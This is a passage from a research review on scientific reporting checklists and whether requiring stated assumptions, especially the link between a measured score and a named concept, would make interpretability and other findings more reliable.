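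Papers that prove theorems face a stricter requirement. Under the third item of the NeurIPS checklist, they must list every assumption of the proof. For example, the sparse shift autoencoder provably recovers whatever varied between its training pairs. The proof doesn't assume that the pairs differed in what people mean by "sentiment", so that assumption falls under the second item, which only encourages a separate limitations section.

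NeurIPS is much stricter about whether authors include the checklist than about what they write in it. Authors may justify an answer in a sentence or two but don't have to, and a "no" is acceptable with a good reason. Reviewers treat the answers as one factor among several. In its 2026 guidance for reviewers of papers on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS calls the checklist a tool they may use and reminds them that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. NeurIPS also tells authors that reviewers will be instructed not to penalise honesty about limitations. Authors would need that protection if they had to list competing interpretations of their own results.

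ACL Rolling Review, the system through which ACL conferences share reviewers, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one and repeats the passage on assumptions almost word for word. However, it requires more detailed answers. An author who answers "yes" must give the section of the paper where the information appears, and one who answers "no" must explain why. The organisers desk-reject submissions that systematically do neither.

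The ACL list also requires authors who analyse bias in a model to answer "which definition of bias are you using?" and to say whether they explicitly stated the definition and the motivation for it. This applies to someone who reports a "bias" direction, but the list has no equivalent question for a "deception" direction. A definition would tell readers what to check the direction against, though it wouldn't show that the direction tracks bias.

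### The brain-imaging checklist

The main reporting checklist for brain imaging is COBIDAS, named after the Committee on Best Practices in Data Analysis and Sharing of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping. *Best practices in data analysis and sharing in neuroimaging using MRI* (Nichols, Das and colleagues, 2017) summarises it. Its headings cover experimental design, image acquisition, preprocessing, statistical modelling, results, data sharing and reproducibility. Reverse inference, or inferring a mental process from an active brain area, is not among them, despite the long dispute over it and Poldrack's place on the committee.

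COBIDAS, a set of recommendations from a scientific society, is meant to help other researchers repeat and check an analysis. A team could describe its scanner, task and statistical threshold thoroughly and still conclude that activity in the insula meant disgust. COBIDAS may leave room for this because it mainly concerns methods and results, while authors tend to make such inferences in the discussion section. Journals decide whether to require it.

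### Checklists about measurement

Psychologists who study measurement ask about the concept much more directly. In *Measurement Schmeasurement* (2020), Jessica Flake and Eiko Fried argued that researchers often leave out the information readers need to judge whether a scale measures what its name suggests. They proposed six questions, which in slightly shortened form are:

1. What is the construct?
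2. Why and how did you select the measure?
3. What measure did you use?
4. How did you turn the responses into a score?
5. Did you modify the measure, and if so, how and why?
6. Did you create the measure on the fly?

The first two come close to asking for the linking assumption. The researchers at the company would have to define anger and justify using their direction to measure it. They might truthfully answer that angry messages scored higher than calm ones. But a reviewer who compared that answer with a description of the messages could notice that nearly all the angry customers wanted a refund, so the direction might be tracking refund requests instead of anger.

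The sixth question shows why the issue matters more for interpretability than for psychology. In psychology, a scale made up for a single study is a warning sign, because nobody has had time to gather evidence about it. Almost every probe is made up for a single study, so an author can rarely cite a long record of research on the same direction, and the justification has to come from the paper itself.

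Flake and Fried's questions and the checklist by Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, are both meant for voluntary use when planning, writing or reviewing a study. Bean and colleagues apply similar ideas to language models, and reviewed 445 benchmarks from conference papers. A benchmark is a set of test items whose score stands for an ability such as reasoning, so its authors also need to link what they measure to a concept, though they measure a model's answers rather than its activations. They found that 78.2 per cent of the benchmarks had a definition of what they measured, but 47.8 per cent measured something with no agreed definition. Only 53.4 per cent came with evidence that they were valid measures.

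Their checklist has eight groups of items. In the first, authors provide a "precise and operational definition for the phenomenon being measured". In the last, they give "a clear rationale for the choice of tasks and metrics" and connect it to that definition. Together, these two items come close to asking for the linking assumption. Several others ask for discriminant evidence. For example, authors should control for unrelated abilities that affect the score and check whether a model's mistakes correlate with something other than the intended concept.

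Bean and colleagues tried the checklist on GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems. Its creators described the kind of problems it contained and acknowledged that solving them takes both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues would have liked a separate assessment of each. They also worried that a model could reason correctly but get the arithmetic wrong, so they suggested letting it answer with an expression such as 3 × (12 + 5), which the benchmark would then evaluate. They concluded that GSM8K is generally valid for school mathematics, but wanted more clarity where people treat it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

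That last concern is about a name that is broader than the evidence supports, as with the feature for "coffee and its cultural significance". An interpretability author could adapt the checklist by replacing "tasks and metrics" with "activations and score". Bean and colleagues recommend publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for each skipped item. They don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item.

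REFORMS is a broader checklist of 32 items for science that relies on machine learning, agreed on by 19 researchers from several disciplines. Under item 3d, authors define the outcome variable, which is whatever their model predicts. According to the accompanying guidance, this variable usually stands in for something that can't be observed directly, as when school grades represent academic performance. Authors should therefore point out where the variable may fail to match the construct it stands for. That instruction appears only in the guidance, so an author who just fills in the checklist could miss it.

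For a probe, the outcome variable is the concept label. If a sentiment probe's labels came from star ratings, a useful answer to item 3d would discuss whether stars measure the critic's opinion or the mood of the film. But that answer would cover only how well the label measures the concept. Klein's biography probes all used the same occupation labels, so the answer to 3d would be the same for every probe, however much its score depended on gender.

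Item 6c also does not distinguish those probes. It asks authors to justify each input to their model as legitimate for the task, but a probe's inputs are thousands of unnamed activations, and nobody can tell in advance which of them encode information about gender.

REFORMS may not apply to interpretability research. Kapoor and colleagues exclude research on machine-learning methods, such as a typical NeurIPS paper, but include research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. That reasonably describes a probing study, because the probe is a machine-learning model and its accuracy is the evidence. They leave unclear cases to authors and referees. They say journals can require the checklist, but authors and referees should decide which items matter for a given study.

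### Checklists about causal conclusions

Epidemiologists have gone furthest in making authors list assumptions one by one. Many of them use Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment. For example, some people carry a gene variant that makes alcohol unpleasant, so they drink less. If they also have less heart disease, the difference may be due to the drinking. That conclusion depends on three assumptions:

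1. Relevance: the variant is associated with how much people drink.
2. Independence: nothing else, such as ancestry, affects both who carries the variant and who gets heart disease.
3. Exclusion restriction: the variant affects heart disease only through drinking.

The STROBE-MR statement, published by Skrivankova, Richmond and colleagues in 2021, is a 20-item checklist for Mendelian randomization studies. Authors using it state the three core instrumental variable assumptions, describe how they assessed or justified them, and report the results. They also discuss whether the assumptions hold when they cover the study's limitations.

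The third assumption closely resembles pathway exclusivity in activation patching, since both rule out an effect by another route. STROBE-MR shows that a specialist field can agree on a short list of such assumptions and put it in a checklist. That field had an advantage because the same three assumptions apply to nearly every Mendelian randomization study. Interpretability researchers use half a dozen methods with different assumptions, some of which are still disputed.

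The TARGET statement (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of studies. Its 21 items are for researchers who use existing records to imitate a hypothetical randomised trial. They describe that trial, including the causal effect they want to estimate and the assumptions that would identify it, and explain how they matched each part to the data. They also report how sensitive the estimate is to those assumptions. Like STROBE-MR, TARGET depends on journals to enforce it.

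Epidemiologists report how they measured each variable, but neither list requires them to state and test the assumption that the variable's name matches what they measured. Suppose researchers measured drinking with a questionnaire, and the answers reflected what people were willing to admit. All three genetic assumptions could hold even if "drinking" was the wrong name for the quantity in the analysis. Interpretability authors could borrow the form of these checklists, but would have to add the assumption about names.

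### Joshi and colleagues: seven blanks

The interpretability proposals of 2026 mostly follow the causal tradition. Joshi and colleagues wrote a one-page checklist with seven items. The table gives each item and an answer the researchers at the invented company could honestly write.

| Item | An honest answer for the "anger" direction |
|---|---|
| 1. What am I measuring? | The change in the handover rate when we add the direction to the activations for calm messages |
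| 2. Which rung of the causal ladder does my method reach? | Intervention |
| 3. Which rung does my claim require? | Association, since "X encodes Y" is the checklist's example of an associational claim |
| 4. Is the method's rung at least as high as the claim's? | Yes |
| 5. Which alternatives have I not ruled out? | Other directions might have the same effect |
| 6. What did I vary to test robustness? | The wording of the messages and the strength of steering |
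| 7. What does the claim apply to, and not beyond? | This model, with written complaints and enquiries in English |

Every answer is accurate, but the name is still wrong. Only item 5 might have led the researchers to catch the mistake. One of its two sample answers, that a "probe may exploit token length, not the concept", gives another explanation for the score. The other, that different circuits might produce the same patching effect, concerns causation. An author who thinks only of circuits can complete the item without considering other explanations for the score, as the researchers did here.

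Elsewhere in the paper, Joshi and colleagues treat the label that a language model writes for a sparse autoencoder feature as a separate kind of claim, which they call semantic assignment. The usual evidence shows that the label predicts when the feature is active on new text, but they think much more evidence is needed to claim that the feature corresponds to the named concept. They also point out that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires data in which one changes and the other doesn't. A question about such data would have been a good eighth item, and the researchers at the company would have struggled to answer it.

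The checklist is voluntary. Joshi and colleagues say they don't want to discourage exploratory work or raise barriers to publication, and that a narrow claim with clear limits can contribute more than a grand one.

### Lin and Liu: five requirements

Lin and Liu want their protocol in conference checklists. It has five requirements:

1. Make clear in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
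2. If the claim is causal, name the identification strategy that supports it.
3. Include a numbered section of identification assumptions. For each one, explain what it asserts, why it is plausible and what evidence exists for it.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could falsify it, an analysis of how the conclusions would change if it were violated, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
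5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

The third and fourth items are much more demanding than anything in the NeurIPS checklist and closely resemble STROBE-MR. All five items concern causation. An author could address the concept's name only by listing an assumption that bears on it, such as monosemanticity for sparse autoencoders.

Lin and Liu apply the protocol to Wang and colleagues' study of indirect objects. In their example, Wang and colleagues would list three assumptions and test the two about causal routes. The third, that the logit difference captures the behaviour, is the only one about what a number means. It appears on the list without a test, although the fourth requirement calls for at least a statement of what would count against each core assumption.

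Lin and Liu are also inconsistent about how much testing they want. At the start of the paper, they ask authors to test or stress at least one core assumption. Their fourth requirement covers every core assumption, but authors can satisfy it with a written statement. A conference that adopted the protocol would have to choose between these versions, because they could require very different amounts of work for a paper with four core assumptions.

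The proposal exempts papers without causal language, which is its reply to people who see interpretability as engineering. Others think it is too early for formal rules, and its reply to them is that authors would only be stating assumptions that their experiments already need. To discourage authors from pasting in standard text, the proposal would give reviewers guidance on telling substantive statements from perfunctory ones. It would also give authors a template for each method, though the templates might encourage pasting too.

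### Lan and colleagues: guidelines that keep changing

Lan and colleagues object to setting fixed rules now. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of how a network performs the same task. A third paper found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results hard to compare. Lan and colleagues think researchers often discover such problems and discuss them in blog comments or on chat servers, where the discussion is easily lost.

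They propose an online platform where people would post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time. Users would also propose guidelines, debate them with evidence and revise them as the field changed. Each claim could have a map of the assumptions, experiments and other claims it depends on. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. A declaration could supply the first entries in such a map, and updates to the map would keep the declaration current after publication.

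Lan and colleagues say that they aren't offering specific guidelines, but a few of their many examples concern the concept's name. They warn that automated labels may not correspond to genuine concepts, and they recommend causal tests and comparison with random networks, though that comparison tests whether training produced the feature, not whether its label is right. They also warn against projecting human stories onto a model's internals and recommend operational or causal descriptions. In a third example, a feature supposedly represents a concept but stays inactive on some instances of it, and they advise authors to measure how many instances it misses. This comes closer to testing the name, but it would not detect a feature that is also active on things outside the concept.

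They also describe an imaginary audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. In it, researchers use activation patching to claim that certain components perform the reasoning, and they measure success by the probability of the answer "urgent". This measure can mislead. Suppose a patch raises the probabilities of "urgent" and "non-urgent" from 0.30 to 0.40 each by taking probability away from irrelevant words. The researchers' score rises by a third, but the logit difference, ln(p_urgent / p_non-urgent), stays at 0, so the patch has not made "urgent" more likely relative to "non-urgent". In the audit, several components that had seemed important turn out to have little or negative effect on this difference.

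The auditors in that example at least address meaning, because they check whether an output score reflects a decision. Lan and colleagues have also built a small tool that prompts a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit meets seven criteria: sufficiency, necessity, sparsity, robustness on new data, causal validation, comparison with null baselines, and stability across random seeds. An explanation could meet all seven criteria even if it gave the circuit the wrong name.

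They want any guidelines to be minimal and think nobody should adopt or trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice. They acknowledge that the platform depends on active users and has none yet.

### Whether anyone has adopted them

None of the three proposals names a conference, workshop or laboratory that has adopted it. The 2026 NeurIPS checklist has no question about causal rungs, identification assumptions or concept names. This is weak evidence of the organisers' view of Lin and Liu's protocol, because the checklist was already in use in April and Lin and Liu published in May. The next NeurIPS checklist will be better evidence. The ACL checklist has no such question either, and its latest listed revision was for October 2024, well before any of the proposals.

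Authors can do all this without a rule. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic chose to write out their criteria for a workspace in one paper, but no laboratory policy required it.

The last column of the table below gives the result of the test with the invented company.

| Checklist or proposal | Closest item | Who enforces it | Does it cover the linking assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2026 | Articulate the implicit assumptions behind empirical results | Organisers desk-reject papers without the checklist; reviewers weigh the answers | Only by implication |
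| ACL Rolling Review | The same, plus a definition of "bias" in papers that analyse it | Organisers desk-reject systematic non-answers; reviewers weigh the rest | Only by implication, though authors must define one concept |
| COBIDAS | Description of the task, analysis and results | Journals, if they choose | No heading for it |
| Flake and Fried | Define the construct and justify the measure | Nobody; voluntary | Yes, for psychological measures |
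| Bean and colleagues | Connect tasks and metrics to the definition of the phenomenon | Nobody; a recommended appendix | Yes, for benchmark scores |
| Kapoor and colleagues (REFORMS) | Note where the outcome variable may not match its construct | Journals, if they choose | Partly: the label, but not the probe's score |
| STROBE-MR | State, justify and assess three causal assumptions | Journals, if they choose | No |
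| TARGET | State the assumptions that identify the causal effect and test sensitivity to them | Journals, if they choose | No |
| Joshi and colleagues | List the alternatives not ruled out | Nobody; voluntary | Only if the author thinks of a rival name |
| Lin and Liu | Number, justify and test identification assumptions | Nobody yet; proposed for NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML | Only where an assumption on the list is about meaning |
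| Lan and colleagues | Check automated labels and avoid human stories about model internals | Nobody yet; the platform has no users | Partly, as examples of advice |

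## Whether mandatory checklists change what authors report

Conference organizers add questions to a checklist so that authors will report details they would otherwise leave out. Researchers have tested whether this works, mostly with checklists in medicine and biology that are much older than the proposals for interpretability. Their studies measure completeness, meaning how many of the required details appear in a paper, which doesn't show whether the paper is correct.

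### Asking for a checklist at PLOS ONE

The largest experiment concerned ARRIVE, a set of guidelines from 2010 for reporting research on animals. Many journals had endorsed the guidelines with little effect on their papers, so Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested a mandatory checklist at the journal PLOS ONE. Between March and June 2015, they randomly divided 1,689 submitted manuscripts into two groups. Staff handled one group as usual. Authors in the other group got an email saying they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, with a page number for each item, before their manuscript could go further. The authors, academic editors and peer reviewers didn't know a trial was taking place.

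PLOS ONE accepted 340 manuscripts from the ordinary group and 332 from the checklist group. Two trained assessors scored each paper on 38 items without knowing its group. No paper satisfied every item. The median paper satisfied 36.8 per cent of the relevant items in the ordinary group and 39.5 per cent in the checklist group. After correction for the number of comparisons, only one item had improved. Reporting of how the animals lived, including their food and hours of light, rose from 52.1 to 74.1 per cent.

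Full compliance was very hard to achieve. If papers satisfied each of 38 items 95 per cent of the time, and the items were independent, only 0.95³⁸, or 14 per cent, would satisfy them all. The results for single items are more informative, but Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect increases of about 20 percentage points and could have missed smaller ones. In the ordinary group, 29.1 per cent of papers stated whether the researchers had assigned animals to treatments at random, compared with 41.5 per cent in the checklist group. By a standard calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference is about 5 to 20 points. Hair and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, though, so another trial would need to confirm it.

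This trial's main weakness as a test of mandatory checklists is that PLOS ONE didn't fully enforce the request. Manuscripts went ahead even if the authors ignored two emails, and 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group had no checklist. Leaving those papers out made little difference. More importantly, nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so an author could cite a page that didn't mention the item. The request also delayed publication slightly, as manuscripts in the checklist group spent a median of nine days in the editorial office, compared with six for the others.

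### The checklist at the Nature journals

In May 2013 the Nature journals introduced a checklist that life sciences authors had to complete while revising a paper. Authors stated whether they had taken certain precautions against bias and where in the paper they reported this. Four especially important items were assigning animals at random, blinding (keeping researchers unaware of which animals had which treatment), calculating the sample size in advance, and reporting which animals the analysis left out.

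*Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares 443 papers submitted to these journals before or after the change with 436 papers on similar topics that other journals published at around the same time. Among the Nature papers with experiments on live animals, the number that addressed all four items rose from 0 of 203 before the change to 31 of 189 (16.4 per cent) after it. In the other journals, it was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after.

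The table compares these results with those for the same four items at PLOS ONE. The figures are percentages of papers, and the two teams' scoring rules differed somewhat.

| Item | PLOS ONE: without → with the request | Nature journals: authors reported the step | Nature journals: authors reported the step or otherwise addressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 29.1 → 41.5 | 1.8 → 11.2 (method described) | 10 → 68 |
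| Blinding | 18.8 → 19.2 | 4.0 → 22.8 | 6 → 63 |
| Sample size calculation | 3.5 → 7.6 | 2.0 → 14.8 | 4 → 64 |
| Excluded animals | 12.6 → 14.5 | 13.9 → 30.7 | Not scored separately |
| All four | 1.5 → 0.9 | Not scored separately | 0 → 16.4 |

Authors in the Nature journals often satisfied a checklist item by stating that they had not taken the precaution it covered. After the change, 64 per cent of papers addressed sample size, but only 15 per cent reported calculating one. The Edinburgh team still considered this an improvement, because readers can allow for a missing precaution if they know about it.

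One of the checklist's statistical items was closer to a declaration of assumptions. The share of animal studies that reported checking the assumptions behind their statistical tests rose from 9 to 27 per cent in the Nature journals, and from 9 to 12 per cent elsewhere. So an item about assumptions can have some effect, though nearly three quarters of the studies in the Nature journals still didn't report the check.

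Many other items changed little or not significantly. The share of papers that gave the animals' sex rose from 36 to 52 per cent, but the rise was not significant after correction. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* also found no significant change in this item at Nature or Cell, the two journals it compares. In the Edinburgh study, 21 per cent of relevant papers came with computer code both before and after the change, but there were only 14 relevant papers before and 24 after. Among experiments on cells or tissue outside the body, only 3.3 per cent addressed all four main items after the change.

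The improvement in the Nature journals coincided with the new policy, but editors and reviewers probably began paying more attention to reporting in general at the same time, and the study can't separate that from the effect of the checklist. The comparison papers came from 198 journals, most of them unlike Nature, so they show trends in the field better than they show what a similar journal would have done without a checklist. The journal *Stroke*, which has required similar details since 2009, had reached comparable levels of reporting.

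### Why the two results differ

The choice of items explains some of the gap between the headline results, since four items are much easier to satisfy than 38. But papers at PLOS ONE hardly improved even on those four. The wording may have mattered more. The Nature checklist asked authors whether they had taken each precaution. ARRIVE asks how they decided on the number of animals and requests "details of any sample size calculation used", so an author who made no calculation could easily think there was nothing to add.

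PLOS ONE also sent its request earlier, soon after submission. Authors completed the Nature checklist during revision, when a prestigious journal was already interested in their paper and they had good reason to comply. The Nature journals also worked with authors to complete the checklist, while PLOS ONE never compared a checklist with a manuscript. However, the Edinburgh team didn't see the completed Nature checklists, so they couldn't tell how strictly editors had enforced them.

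A small randomised trial at *BMJ Open* provides more direct evidence about checking. The journal already required authors to submit CONSORT, the main reporting checklist for clinical trials. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, studied 24 manuscripts submitted with the checklist. For half of them, a researcher who knew CONSORT well compared eight items with the text and wrote to the authors about anything missing. The rest had ordinary peer review. After one round of review, the checked group reported 1.43 more of the eight items (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58), adjusted for how complete each manuscript was at the start. Both groups had submitted the checklist, so submitting it can't explain the difference.

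Besides the small sample, the trial's main weakness is how the researchers scored the six manuscripts, three in each group, that the journal rejected and so never received in revised form. They reasoned that rejecting a poorly reported trial is an editorial success, so they gave each of these manuscripts a score of 8 minus its original score. A rejected manuscript that originally reported two items therefore counted as reporting six.

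Completed checklists need checking because authors' answers can be unreliable. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) examined 12 randomly selected published trials from three journals that required the checklist. Six of the papers needed a specialised version of CONSORT, and none of their authors had used it. Only one of the other six had a checklist that matched the paper on every item examined. Twelve papers are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an inaccurate checklist can get through peer review.

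### Endorsement without enforcement

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 clinical trials, to compare journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that don't. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, and five of these differences were statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. The largest of the five was for allocation concealment, which prevents the people enrolling patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. The share of trials that described it adequately was 1.81 times as high in endorsing journals (99 per cent confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61).

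This too is only a correlation. None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, and a journal that endorses CONSORT may also have more careful editors or attract more careful authors. "Endorsement" could mean anything from a favourable editorial to a compulsory checklist, and Turner and colleagues had too little information to assess enforcement. Three of the review's five authors also ran the CONSORT group. The review's search covered evaluations up to March 2010, and it doesn't appear to have been updated.

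Later research gives little support to milder measures. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* describes a review of nine other guidelines that was inconclusive about whether journal endorsement is associated with more complete papers. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of templates that put the guidance in front of authors while they were writing, and found no reliable evidence that the templates improved completeness.

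Another journal, the *Journal of Neurophysiology*, revised its instructions to authors after a 2016 audit drew attention to poor statistical reporting. According to *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness*, several practices were no better, or were worse, in the 580 papers the journal published in 2019 and 2020. For example, 40 per cent did not define a threshold for statistical significance. This is a before-and-after comparison at one journal, but it suggests that authors can ignore instructions for years if nobody enforces them.

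These results don't show how COBIDAS has affected brain-imaging papers. Counting the COBIDAS items that recent papers report wouldn't show this either, because careful laboratories might report the same details without the checklist. A useful study would compare papers published before and after journals made the checklist compulsory, using similar papers from journals that didn't as a control.

### Machine-learning conferences

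The evidence from machine learning is weaker on cause and effect, though some of it covers thousands of papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) reports on a programme that NeurIPS introduced in 2019, which combined a code submission policy, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers, and a reproducibility checklist. Because all three began together, a rise in the number of papers with code wouldn't show that the checklist worked. The code submission policy would be the more obvious cause.

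The main conferences on language processing introduced their own reproducibility checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 anonymous responses to it and found evidence that authors reported more about efficiency, validation performance, summary statistics and hyperparameters (the settings researchers choose before training) after its introduction. This is another before-and-after comparison, so reporting might have improved anyway as the field paid more attention to reproducibility.

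Magnusson and colleagues also found that submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This doesn't show that answering "yes" helps, because thorough authors can truthfully answer "yes" more often, and reviewers may accept their papers for being thorough. Similarly, reviewers rated submissions that promised open code as more reproducible, but teams that share code may be more careful in other ways. Authors who hear that "yes" answers correlate with acceptance may still conclude that "yes" is the safer answer, whether or not it is accurate, and some had already given the same answer to every question.

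*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, August 2026) examines how carefully authors complete the current ACL checklist. It analyses all 3,214 checklists that EMNLP, a major language-processing conference, published for its 2025 main-track and Findings papers. Findings takes papers that narrowly miss the main track or make a smaller contribution. Jinnath and Zhao extracted the answers with a language model and found three errors when they checked 2,911 items by hand.

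Many answers were careless. At least one contradiction appeared in 15.5 per cent of main-track checklists and 18.1 per cent of Findings checklists. For example, some authors denied using any datasets or other research materials and then claimed to have documented them. The abstract gives 6 per cent for all checklists, which doesn't fit either figure. When main-track authors answered "no", about 45 per cent of their explanations were missing or had ten words or fewer. When authors answered "yes", they often cited the same few sections for unrelated questions. Some cited a limitations section as their discussion of risks when it covered only technical problems.

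Jinnath and Zhao's measures are rough. A short explanation can be adequate, such as the five-word "We collected no new data." They also describe 53 per cent of authors as dismissing the risks of their work, but authors can truthfully report that they didn't discuss any risks without denying that risks exist. Jinnath and Zhao did not compare the papers with ones written before the checklist, or systematically check the answers against the papers, so their study shows how authors treat the form but not whether it changed what they published.

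In 2024 NeurIPS tested a language model that checked papers against the conference checklist and gave authors feedback on their answers. Authors volunteered 234 papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 70 per cent of those surveyed considered the assistant useful and 70 per cent intended to revise their paper or their answers. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate (20 of 52) or too strict (14 of 52). Volunteers may be keener than other authors, and some who intended to revise may not have done so. Goldberg and colleagues found signs that the assistant had improved some submissions, but they couldn't attribute the changes to it with confidence.

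### Which conditions a linking-assumption item would meet

At PLOS ONE and the Nature journals, reporting improved mostly on items that covered information authors already had, such as what they fed their mice or whether they calculated a sample size. Authors also largely have the information needed to state a linking assumption. Someone who has trained a probe knows which score they calculated and which concept they named, so they can state the connection without running another experiment.

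Testing the assumption is different, because an author who never changed the gender in a biography can't report how that change affected the "surgeon" score. If authors responded to a question about rival interpretations as authors in the Nature journals did to the one about sample size, about 64 papers in 100 would address such interpretations and only about 15 would report a test. This compares mouse experiments with probes, so the numbers are not a forecast. But a requirement would probably produce more statements such as "we did not test whether the direction tracks refund requests" than tests.

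Those admissions would be useful only if authors felt safe making them. "We did not do this" was a complete answer on the Nature checklist, but conference authors may still worry about what reviewers will think, particularly if they believe papers with more "yes" answers do better.

Different readers would also have to judge the item in the same way. Assessors in the PLOS ONE trial agreed almost perfectly on whether a title named the animal species (kappa 0.90), but no better than chance on whether a paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test (kappa −0.03). Like Lin and Liu's audit, this suggests that reviewers would agree more often on whether a paper has a section headed "linking assumption" than on whether that section justifies calling a direction "anger".

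Checking would be the hardest part for conferences to provide. In the *BMJ Open* trial, the expert spent an average of 87 minutes on eight items, or about 11 minutes each. At that rate, checking one extra item in 500 interpretability papers would take about 90 hours. A linking assumption would probably take longer to check than a CONSORT item, because the checker has to understand the experiment well enough to think of other interpretations. A language model could flag a missing statement, but the complaints from NeurIPS authors suggest that a person would have to review its judgements.

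Conferences collect their checklists when authors submit the paper, as PLOS ONE did. They can reject a paper with no checklist, which PLOS ONE did not do, but this only ensures that authors return the form. A journal that asks for the statement during revision, and has an editor read it before accepting the paper, would come closer to the conditions at Nature.

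## Whether stated assumptions make published claims more reliable

A paper can report everything on a checklist and still be wrong, so the case for a declaration depends largely on whether findings hold up better when authors state their assumptions. No study appears to have tested this in interpretability. Lin and Liu propose a disclosure rule but don't test it. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) also proposes, without testing it, that authors attach a "mechanism card" to any explanation they present as mechanistic. The card would state what they assume about the mechanism and how their measurements relate to the hidden quantities behind them. The part about measurements is close to a linking assumption.

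All the evidence is therefore indirect, and it comes from fields where authors already state assumptions or commit themselves to a plan. Stating an assumption could help authors notice that it is doubtful and correct themselves, help reviewers catch the error before publication, or help later researchers know what to test. At the invented company, someone who had to write "this direction tracks anger, whatever the customer wants" might have looked at the messages again. A reviewer could have asked for a test on polite refund requests, and if neither happened, another team could have run that test a year later. Evidence for one of these effects is only weak evidence for the others, because they depend on different people.

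### Mendelian randomisation

The closest thing to a natural test comes from Mendelian randomisation, the genetic method that the STROBE-MR checklist covers. Suppose that people with a certain variant have four fewer drinks a week on average (the exposure), and that their blood pressure (the outcome) is 2 points lower. If the variant lowers blood pressure only by reducing drinking, each weekly drink adds 2/4, or half a point:

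effect of exposure = (variant's association with the outcome) / (variant's association with the exposure)

*Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization* (Burgess, Woolf and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers can use data to verify only one of the method's three assumptions, relevance. They have to defend the other two, independence and the exclusion restriction, with biological knowledge and indirect evidence.

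The STROBE-MR checklist appeared in October 2021, and two reviews give an idea of what papers were like before it had much influence. *Investigating the transparency of reporting in two-sample summary data Mendelian randomization studies* (Woolf, Di Cara and colleagues, 2022) examined papers that used a popular online tool. *Reporting and methodological quality of studies that use Mendelian randomisation* (Gibson, Spiga and colleagues, 2022) examined papers based on UK Biobank, a large health database. Two more recent reviews, *Mendelian randomization studies on coronary artery disease* (2024) and *Estimating the causal effect of cardiometabolic conditions on socioeconomic and healthcare outcomes* (Pedron, Tan and colleagues, 2026), cover papers from both before and after the checklist.

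| Review | Papers | What the papers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Woolf and colleagues | 87 | Enough detail to assess relevance in 44%, independence in 31% and the exclusion restriction in 89% |
| Gibson and colleagues | 116 | All three assumptions stated correctly in 13% and incorrectly in 35%; not all stated in 52% |
| *Mendelian randomization studies on coronary artery disease* | Not all dated | All three clearly verified, in the reviewers' judgement, in 37% |
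| Pedron and colleagues | 16 | Relevance mentioned in 56%, independence in 63% and the exclusion restriction in 88% |

These reviews used different samples and scoring rules, so the table can't show a trend. It does show that researchers often leave out assumptions they could find in any textbook on the method.

Gibson and colleagues found that authors often misstated an assumption by writing that the variant must be unrelated to anything that confounds the exposure and the outcome. That largely repeats the exclusion restriction and leaves out ancestry, which can affect both the variants people carry and their health. Yet 98 per cent of the papers included a sensitivity analysis, a check on whether a broken assumption had biased the result. Many authors were evidently checking assumptions that they couldn't state correctly. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that writing down an assumption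 will make authors think about it, although most of these authors weren't using a checklist.

#### COVID-19 before COVID-19

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in interpreting Mendelian randomization studies with a disease as the exposure*, found a way to detect a violated assumption without redoing the analysis. They reviewed 57 studies of whether COVID-19 causes other health problems. All 57 took the genetic variants' association with COVID-19 from one group of people and their association with the outcome, such as heart disease, from another. This design is common and normally sensible.

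But the outcome data came largely from before the pandemic. Nobody in those groups could have had COVID-19, so the variants could not have affected their health through the disease. Relevance therefore failed for most of the outcome data, because the variant's association with having had COVID-19 was zero there. Using an association from another group as the formula's denominator doesn't fix that.

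Of the 57 studies, 35 reported a possible association anyway. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the variants are related to lung, autoimmune and inflammatory diseases, which could affect other conditions independently of the virus. In 45 studies, the authors treated their result, positive or null, as evidence about the consequences of COVID-19.

Most of these authors had checked relevance. In 54 studies they chose variants by their p-values, and in 26 they also reported the F-statistic, a standard measure of how strongly the variants predict the exposure. But both checks used the group in which people did have COVID-19. Relevance is the only one of the three assumptions that data can verify, yet neither authors nor reviewers caught the violation.

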